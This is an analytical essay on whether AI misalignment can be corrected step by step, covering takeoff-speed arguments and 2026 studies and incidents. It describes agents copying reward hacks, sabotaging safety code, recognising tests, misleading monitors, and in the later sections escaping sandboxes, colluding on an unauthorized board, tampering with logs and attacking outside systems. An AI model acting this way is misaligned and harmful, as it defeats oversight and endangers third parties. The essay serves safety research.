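This is positive only when p is above 90%. If p rises smoothly from 10% to 95% over several generations, the AI behaves perfectly in every generation until the last. Researchers could try to provoke such problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agreed that this would help, but only to the extent that researchers foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the real system.

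He also argued that weak AI cannot solve the problem for us, because a system too weak to be dangerous would not stop another developer from building a dangerous one months later, and one strong enough to stop them would itself be dangerous. Applied to safety research, the argument is that any AI able to solve alignment would already need to be aligned.

### The case for a gradual takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano predicted that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years, several times the usual rate. His main reason was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be very valuable, and many companies would be competing to build it, so a sudden jump is unlikely.

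The standard counterexample was human evolution. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that a human brain is only four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same architecture, yet people went to the moon. Christiano replied that evolution had hardly selected chimpanzees for science and technology, so a small change in what it selected for could produce a large gain. He argued that AI developers select for usefulness all along, so they should have found the easy gains earlier.

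If Christiano is right, the first AI able to do serious harm will appear when many other AIs are nearly as capable and can help monitor it. This weakens the argument that one system has to do everything.

OpenAI's 2022 plan for alignment research was to train AI with human feedback, then train AI to help people evaluate AI, and finally train AI to do alignment research. OpenAI argued that evaluating research is much easier than producing it, and that a system needs human-level ability only in the relevant fields to be useful. It also conceded that even the least capable model that could help might be too dangerous if it was not aligned, which is almost exactly Yudkowsky's objection.

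### Gradual progress and successful correction

Supporters of the plan often merge the claim that AI has improved gradually so far with the claim that people can correct it as long as it keeps improving gradually. The record of past progress can support the first claim without supporting the second.

The pace of AI progress matters because repairs take time. Suppose a system starts with 100 serious flaws, and developers need four months to find a problem, fix it and test the fix. Suppose each of these cycles removes half of the remaining flaws. If AI takes 24 months to get from the first warning signs to a dangerous level, developers can complete six cycles, leaving fewer than two flaws. If it takes 6 months, they can complete only one cycle, leaving 50.

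That calculation assumes every flaw is visible from the start. If 10 of the 100 flaws appear only at the dangerous level, more than 11 will still remain after six cycles. A slower pace would not remove those 10, which are the ones Yudkowsky was worried about.

The number of cycles depends on the length of each cycle as well as the length of the window, so if AI halves both, the number stays the same. Using AI for safety research is meant to shorten the cycle, and how well this works depends on which part of the cycle takes longest. If research takes three months and checking takes one, making research ten times as fast shortens the cycle to 1.3 months, and four cycles fit into a 6-month window. If research takes one month and checking takes three, the same speedup still leaves a cycle of 3.1 months, and only one fits.

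### The pace up to late 2026

Capabilities have mostly risen in small steps. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the record rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026 in eight steps, none larger than 2.8 points. This fits Christiano's picture of gradual progress better than it fits a sudden jump, although single skills have jumped. For example, AlphaZero passed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

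Small steps can still follow one another quickly. METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. Its original data showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a developer who took four months to make each repair would finish when the newest models could do tasks twice as long as when the repair began.

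In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The figures suggested a sharp acceleration in pretraining. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026).

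overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Since e^−0.99 ≈ 0.37 and e^−0.76 ≈ 0.47, the probability given to the correct token rose from a geometric average of 37% to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

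In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, loss would take 33 months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, enough time for eight four-month repair cycles. At the new rate, it would take less than five months, enough for one.

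The break may have a mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the fast decline should end once that backlog of research is used up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

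### What loss leaves out

Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from RL. Loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously over those almost three years.

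Conversely, loss broke its trend in 2026 while two broad capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer reasoning. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore does not mean that AI is becoming useful or dangerous seven times as fast.

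Pachocki published the figures as a step towards common limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes how each laboratory would promise not to cross a given level of loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This would turn the hope of having enough time into a rule. Kaplan supports shared limits but objects that loss does not reflect RL, so a limit on loss would encourage laboratories to rely more on RL, which brings its own alignment problems.

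Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap on loss would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same loss still gained capability 52% as fast as the best such models overall. If this also holds for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the cap would at most halve the pace. A 6-month window would then become about 11.5 months, giving developers two full repair cycles instead of one.

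### AI that speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky expected the real jump only when AI became good at AI research, so the smooth progress of earlier years was a weak test of that prediction. A stronger test has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasons for either conclusion.

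Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the researchers' speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who did not see the redacted evidence, works backwards from METR's estimate. Capabilities depend on training computation and better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find, and Cotra's final guess is that labour must become about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve, but METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and question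 framing.

The blogger nostalgebraist gives a sceptical reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may just have gained the same benefit from RL later. Epoch AI likewise links an acceleration in capabilities to the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

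One doubling is consistent with both readings, but they differ on what should happen next. A single benefit from RL would leave Anthropic's progress at about twice the old rate, whereas AI that keeps improving its own research should raise the rate again.

### Safety research by AI

METR's estimate is about capabilities and does not measure how much faster safety research has become. Published results on safety research are fewer and less impressive. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation requires judging what is worth measuring, and developers have no automatic test of that judgement to use as a reward in RL.

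AI does better when people have already chosen the question. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 project in which AI agents investigated 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. The agents found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like a trap. AI contributed to a useful safety result here, but the result is a problem for step-by-step correction. A model that recognizes an alignment test can behave well in the test and differently elsewhere, and its developers may then record a problem as fixed when it isn't.

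These results bear on the claim that an AI able to help with alignment must already be dangerous. The claim is false for work with clear goals, such as programming and running experiments, because AI began helping with that work long before any AI could take over the world. It may still be true for the judgement that safety research most lacks, since an AI that knows what could go wrong with a superintelligence would probably know how to make it go wrong.

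### Checking work that people could not have done

OpenAI's 2022 plan assumes that people can evaluate alignment research more easily than they can produce it, which is the step critics doubt most. The assumption is true of mathematical proofs, which a computer can check. But alignment researchers still disagree about arguments that Yudkowsky and Christiano made in plain English years ago, so it is hard to see how they would reliably grade an AI's subtler arguments. If developers train the AI on the researchers' grades, they will also reward work that only looks convincing.

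Even programs that pass their tests can be inadequate. METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in a well-known benchmark.

The best reply is that much safety research produces tools, which researchers can test on cases where they know the answer instead of judging the research by reading it. They could hide a harmful behaviour in each of 60 models and ask an AI-designed detector to find it. If the detector found all 60, they could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of behaviours like those. They would not need to trust the AI that designed the detector or understand how it arrived at the design.

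This reply works for problems that people can plant, but not for behaviours that nobody has thought of, or for the question of whether a detector will still work on a much more capable model. Researchers have no known answers to check against in those cases, which are the ones the first-try argument is about. AI can therefore shorten the repair cycle for known problems while leaving the chance of an unknown one almost unchanged.

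### Institutions and the time available

AI's effects may lag well behind its abilities because hospitals, courts and companies can take years to reorganize around a new tool. Models' weakness at open-ended work could delay these effects further. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

If institutions do set the pace of adoption, society has more time to correct harms from widespread AI use than we would expect from the capability curves. Slow adoption gives less protection against a system that causes harm inside the company that built it, before any other institution has adopted it. Slow institutions can also delay repairs, since a flaw that needs a new law or professional standard may take years to fix, however quickly engineers work. Developers can sometimes give themselves more time, as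 OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but competitors need not wait.

### Measuring the time left for correction

The objection assumes a sudden takeoff, which has not happened so far. Developers found and fixed many problems over a long series of steadily better models, so the question has changed for those models. Several measurements could show that the objection applies again.

The most direct test would compare the time available to fix a problem with the time the fix takes. For each serious problem, developers would record when it first appeared in a weak form, when a model first became capable of doing real damage with it, and how long it took to produce a fix that passed independent tests. The time between the first two dates is the window for repair. The objection would apply again if that window kept shrinking relative to the repair time, and would be hard to deny once the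 window became shorter than the repair time.

METR could also repeat its assessment at Anthropic every six months. Three estimates of twice the old pace would support nostalgebraist's explanation. Estimates of 2, 4 and 8 times the old pace, without a matching increase in computation, would mean that each improvement was speeding up the next, as Yudkowsky predicted. These assessments have to include unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer when the data include internal models, so the public might otherwise see it only after the window had closed. Even with internal access, it can take time to recognize that models have crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low, but found it plausible that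 they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

To test the first-try argument, researchers would need to count the serious problems in each new generation of AI that had no weaker form in the generation before, and the old problems that came back after a fix. Measuring pace alone would not be enough. If almost every problem had appeared earlier in a weaker form and few returned, gradual correction would deserve more trust. If a growing share had no weaker form earlier, more time would help much less, and so would an AI assistant that is good only at fixing problems people can already describe.

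## Evidence on whether the old objections return as systems become more capable

Counting the flaws in each generation of AI helps only if we can learn something about much more capable systems by studying present ones. Researchers disagree about whether we can, and their views on this affect how they interpret almost every experiment.

### What good behaviour is worth

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the old objections concern an AI that could overpower humanity. Until an AI reaches that point, it may behave well because it is deceptively aligned, but the argument doesn't depend on deception. An AI might behave well because the actions that serve its goals are also the ones its developers want, until it gains options that no earlier system had. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food contained energy. Nobody observing early humans would have seen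 them choose sweetness without energy, because calorie-free sweeteners didn't exist yet. Similarly, developers might learn how an AI's goals differ from theirs only when they can no longer change the AI's goals.

Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who have all studied how neural networks learn, think the objections rest on a mistaken picture of training. One common argument holds that training will probably produce a network with bad goals, because such networks vastly outnumber those with good goals and most of them would look fine in training. Belrose and Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize, since networks that memorize their training data and fail on everything else also vastly outnumber those that learn the pattern. Turner argued in 2022 that a network need not come to want reward, because reward strengthens whatever calculations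 led to it and may leave the network with useful habits but no interest in reward itself. These critics also think that a theory of trained networks should have predicted something about existing networks by now, since nobody can check a theory that predicts only the final disaster until it is too late.

A defender of the book can reply that the end of a process is sometimes easier to predict than its course. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing which corner will melt first. That is a fair answer, but it means the book's confidence has to rest on the argument about goals, since its predictions have rarely been tested.

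Good behaviour can be weak evidence against an objection even when misbehaviour is strong evidence for it. Suppose a model would misbehave in some test with probability 5% if the objection is right and 1% if it is wrong. Misbehaviour then multiplies the odds in favour of the objection by 5, while good behaviour multiplies them by about 0.96. If the probabilities are instead 60% and 20%, misbehaviour triples the odds and good behaviour halves them. So if frequent misbehaviour in one model supports the objection, its absence in the next is some evidence against it.

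Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares could still accept evidence about why a model behaves well. For example, a method might read a network's goals from its internal activity and correctly predict what the network will do with options it has never had before. The critics should be troubled if several independently trained models developed goals that nothing in training rewarded, and those goals survived attempts to remove them. The evidence up to late 2026 is less direct than either of these.

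### When cheating changes more than cheating

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat on programming tests makes a model worse at anything else. Developers had once hoped it would not. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks from Anthropic's own training runs, choosing ones where the cheats worked.

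As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When the researchers had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked it about its goals, about half of its answers came with reasoning about how to appear aligned. Training with human feedback made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved in more complex tasks.

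The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much, but the wider misbehaviour fell by at least 75%. One explanation relies on the view that language models predict what an author would write. An author who cheats against instructions is probably dishonest in other ways too, but one who cheats with permission need not be.

These results support the worry that RL can change a model in ways nobody chose, which matters for every proposal that relies on a well-behaved base model. They fit less well with the idea that RL on hard tasks inevitably builds a fixed alien goal, since one change in the instructions removed most of the effect. The researchers supplied the cheats and picked the vulnerable tasks, so although the experiment shows what cheating can lead to, it doesn't measure how often it happens in normal training.

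### Consistent errors and random ones

Many of the old objections assume that a capable AI pursues its goal consistently. Omohundro expected capable systems to remove their own inconsistencies. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether models' mistakes become more consistent as the models improve. They usually asked a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

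error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has a squared error of 16, but its average is right, so its incoherence is 1. The first model's mistakes look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, while the second's look like accidents.

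The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Even on a single question, errors were more incoherent in the runs with longer reasoning, although these were about as accurate as the shorter runs. The pattern therefore did not arise just because hard questions take longer.

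Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of increasing size to imitate a simple optimization procedure. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so variance came to account for most of the error. They concluded that failures of future AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal, and that this makes research on reward hacking relatively more important.

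This is the best evidence against the expectation that capability by itself produces consistent optimizers. But incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. If bias² falls from 40 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, incoherence rises from 50% to 67%, even though the model has become more reliable. The measure also depends on what counts as the outcome. An agent that tries a different trick each time to get the same undeserved score looks erratic if we compare its programs, but consistent if we compare its scores. In METR's 2025 tests, o3 cheated every time on one task, which is pure bias. The models in the incoherence study also date from 2025, before developers trained agents to work on a single task for many hours.

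### Cheating that spreads

Most tests of reward hacking examine one model working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined what happens when agents can see each other's work. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six commercial models, and most used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task, so it could pass every test only by disobeying them.

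In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. In another experiment, small teams shared a file that listed each teammate's last program and marked it as accepted if it had passed the tests. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The models' weights were the same in both cases. A single sentence could also start the cheating. When agents working alone read that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty file and no such sentence.

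Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them also cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. In teams with one cheater and no accepted label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

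An agent that sees another agent cheat can take it as permission and copy the method. The labels' effect suggests that permission matters, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that the method matters too. A safety design that works for one model may therefore fail for a team of identical copies. Someone who corrects AI step by step also has to keep later agents from copying the mistakes of earlier ones.

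The effect did not always last. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had started with an empty file. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

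Cheating also did not simply rise with capability. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. These results count against the claim that stronger models must be more prone to cheat. They don't settle which developer's methods are better, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

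### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had placed the agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments), but according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board, and 700 took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent recognized the plan as malicious and refused to join.

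OpenAI first said that the agents' aim was to steal solutions, but METR and Redwood Research, whose staff investigated the incident together, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. That is close to what critics expected from training on scores. Turner claimed only that trained networks need not care about reward, but the finding is a problem for anyone who takes his argument to mean that they won't. The incident is also relevant to debate, which relies on AIs competing when they could collude, and to plans to contain a question-answering AI by isolating it. But the agents apparently sought a good score on the exercise they were given, and there is no sign that they had a lasting aim beyond it.

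Anthropic found similar but smaller incidents. Four Claude models had entered real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, in seven runs that each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave an early account of three of the incidents in July. At the time, the company thought these were closer to operational failures because the models often said they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September and now thinks the models read the evidence in a biased way that let them continue, and that they were reckless about possible harm.

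The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record and changed what it saw. Making the setting look more real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, although it mentioned possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence that the system was real was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often when that would have ended its task.

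Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated its actions as permitted. It continued to interact with the target in 69% of restarts, and in 67% when researchers added evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. This model's conduct therefore still depended on signs of what people allowed, which gives some support to the view that training can teach such limits.

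Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task, but the case shows how an overseer can fail without anyone setting out to deceive it. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged about half of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it concluded from the reasoning that the setting was simulated.

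### Newer models

If the objections returned steadily as capability grew, each new model should behave worse than the last. Anthropic tested eight models in simulated versions of the incidents. In one simulation, the exercise could not be solved within the permitted limits, and researchers counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as attacking an outsider's system. In another, the model could finish an ordinary programming task only by trying to leave its sandbox.

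| Model | Severely harmful act | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox have generally become rarer. Severely harmful acts show no steady trend, and Mythos 5 stands out from the models before and after it. Mythos 5.1, the most capable of these models, never tried to leave the sandbox, but it still did something severely harmful in a third of the other runs.

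A training choice partly explains the Mythos 5 result. Anthropic had prepared impossible tasks that reward a model for accepting that they can't be completed, but left them out of the final version because weak evidence suggested they made models lazy. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from halfway through RL and continued training it with more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the copy had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model. Because both started from the same point, this is much better evidence about causes than a comparison of different products. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

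RL with flawed scoring can have the opposite effect. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat and put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. But in Opus 5, biased reasoning fell sharply between the early and late stages of RL. The amount of RL therefore seems to matter less than what it rewards, at least for models at this level.

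The evidence from OpenAI's recent models is also mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to get around its safety training significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model also respects restrictions more often, but its written reasoning has become harder to monitor, and it can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorized or report accurately on its work, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

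OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness". Anthropic, also trying to avoid laziness, left the special tasks out of Mythos 5, though it now doubts that those tasks caused much of it. Two cases prove little, but a model that gives up less easily may also be less willing to stop at a boundary. If so, commercial pressure for persistent agents would bring some objections back even if greater capability alone did not.

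### Why the trends are hard to read

Test awareness can make a model look either better or worse than it is. Let s be the probability that a model thinks it is in a test. Let h_T be its rate of harmful acts when it thinks so, and h_R its rate when it thinks the situation is real. The rate that researchers measure is

s · h_T + (1 − s) · h_R

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test (h_T) and 10% of the time when it doesn't (h_R). If it suspects half of the tests, researchers measure a misbehavior rate of 5.5%. If its successor has the same two rates but suspects 90% of the tests, they measure 1.9%. The successor appears much safer, although it has only become better at recognizing tests.

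Anthropic's simulations suggest the reverse problem, because in every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, the model had correctly said that its surroundings were simulated. The measured rates of severe harm may therefore overstate what these models would do in a situation they believed was real. This is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic suspects that models tend to conclude this because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

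Developers also change the training between models, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of capability. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and strengthened its alignment training and monitoring. It restarted one large RL run only on August 28, under new requirements. If later models behave better, the improvement may come from these changes, from greater capability or from both. According to the old objections, greater capability makes alignment harder, but developers can mask that effect for as long as their increasing efforts keep pace with it.

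The public also sees only some of the evidence. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, will not appear in a chart of released models. Suppose half of all candidate models misbehave in 2% of tests and the other half in 6%. If a company releases every candidate, its released models average 4%. If it then starts holding back the worse ones, the average falls to 2%, even though its training methods have not improved. Holding back a bad model is good practice, but anyone studying trends needs its test results too.

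Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions during cyber testing, most of them by Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts likewise cannot be used to rank the models without the number and kind of runs behind each one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also notes that in one incident the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, whereas Anthropic's own incidents began with a configuration error.

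The number of incidents found depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A later scan of 481 million found no others of similar severity. For the Hugging Face incident, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which decided what period the investigation would cover. METR states, in a post reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the post mentions. According to The Decoder, METR had urged companies in late July, before that investigation, to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

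### A better test

To find out whether greater capability makes the objections apply again, researchers would have to vary capability and training separately. They could pretrain models of four sizes on the same data and give copies of each size four different amounts of RL, from none to a lot. Half of the copies would also get a fixed amount of alignment training, for 32 combinations in total. Training each combination several times would show how much the results vary by chance. The smaller models would be fairly cheap to train, but only large developers could afford the rest.

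Let h be the rate of serious violations, S the model's size on a logarithmic scale, and R the number of times the developers have doubled its RL above some starting amount. For the models that received RL, researchers could then estimate

ln(h / (1 − h)) = a + bS + cR + dSR

Here b is the effect of size when R is zero, c is the effect of RL when S is zero, and d measures how the effect of RL changes with size. If c is 0.5 and d is 0, each doubling of RL multiplies the odds of a violation by e^0.5, or about 1.6, for models of every size. If d is 0.1, the factor is still 1.6 for a model with S = 0, but rises to e^0.8, or about 2.2, for a model with S = 3. If an old objection returns as systems become more capable, b or d should be positive. If both were zero or negative, and c was positive only when the scoring had flaws, improving the training tasks would be a more promising remedy than limiting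 capability.

The tasks should include work that the overseer cannot check. Researchers could use a weak overseer, such as a small model or a person without training in the subject, and keep a reliable way to check the work, such as a computer-checked proof or a flaw they had planted. They would count violations the overseer could notice separately from those only the researchers could detect. Suppose both rates are 20% in the smallest models. If both fell to about 2% in the largest, training would have taught the models something more general than how to satisfy the overseer. If the first fell to 2% and the second stayed near 20%, the models would mostly have learned to satisfy the overseer. This comparison would bear more directly on Yudkowsky and Soares's dispute with their critics than any incident so far.

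Researchers would also need to estimate how often each model suspects it is being tested, using its written reasoning and internal activity, and compare models at similar levels of suspicion. Tasks copied from real use would help, as long as the copies can't affect anyone. Some experiments should involve teams, since GPT-5.6 Luna could look honest alone but cheat after seeing one example of cheating accepted.

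The number of runs matters because the worst behaviour may be rare. The first three incidents Anthropic found involved six runs among about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 5,000 runs has an 81% chance of finding no such runs. Researchers could partly compensate by focusing on conditions that seem to cause trouble, such as impossible tasks and unclear permission, but then they could no longer read the overall rate directly from the results.

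Both sides should publish their predictions before anyone trains the largest models. The forecasters would see the results for the three smaller sizes and predict the violation rates for the fourth, including the rate for work that the overseer can't check. Vaid made predictions on a smaller scale, recording a range for each expected result before every experiment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, which would be a natural place to record the forecasts.

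None of these models could overpower the people testing it, so Yudkowsky and Soares could accept every result and still expect failure later. But the forecasts would test whether people can extrapolate from one level of capability to the next. If forecasts based on the smaller models repeatedly missed serious new problems in the largest, nobody should trust a longer extrapolation to systems that people can't correct. If the forecasts kept succeeding over several generations of models, even for violations the overseer could not see, the critics would have made the kind of successful prediction they have asked of the other side.
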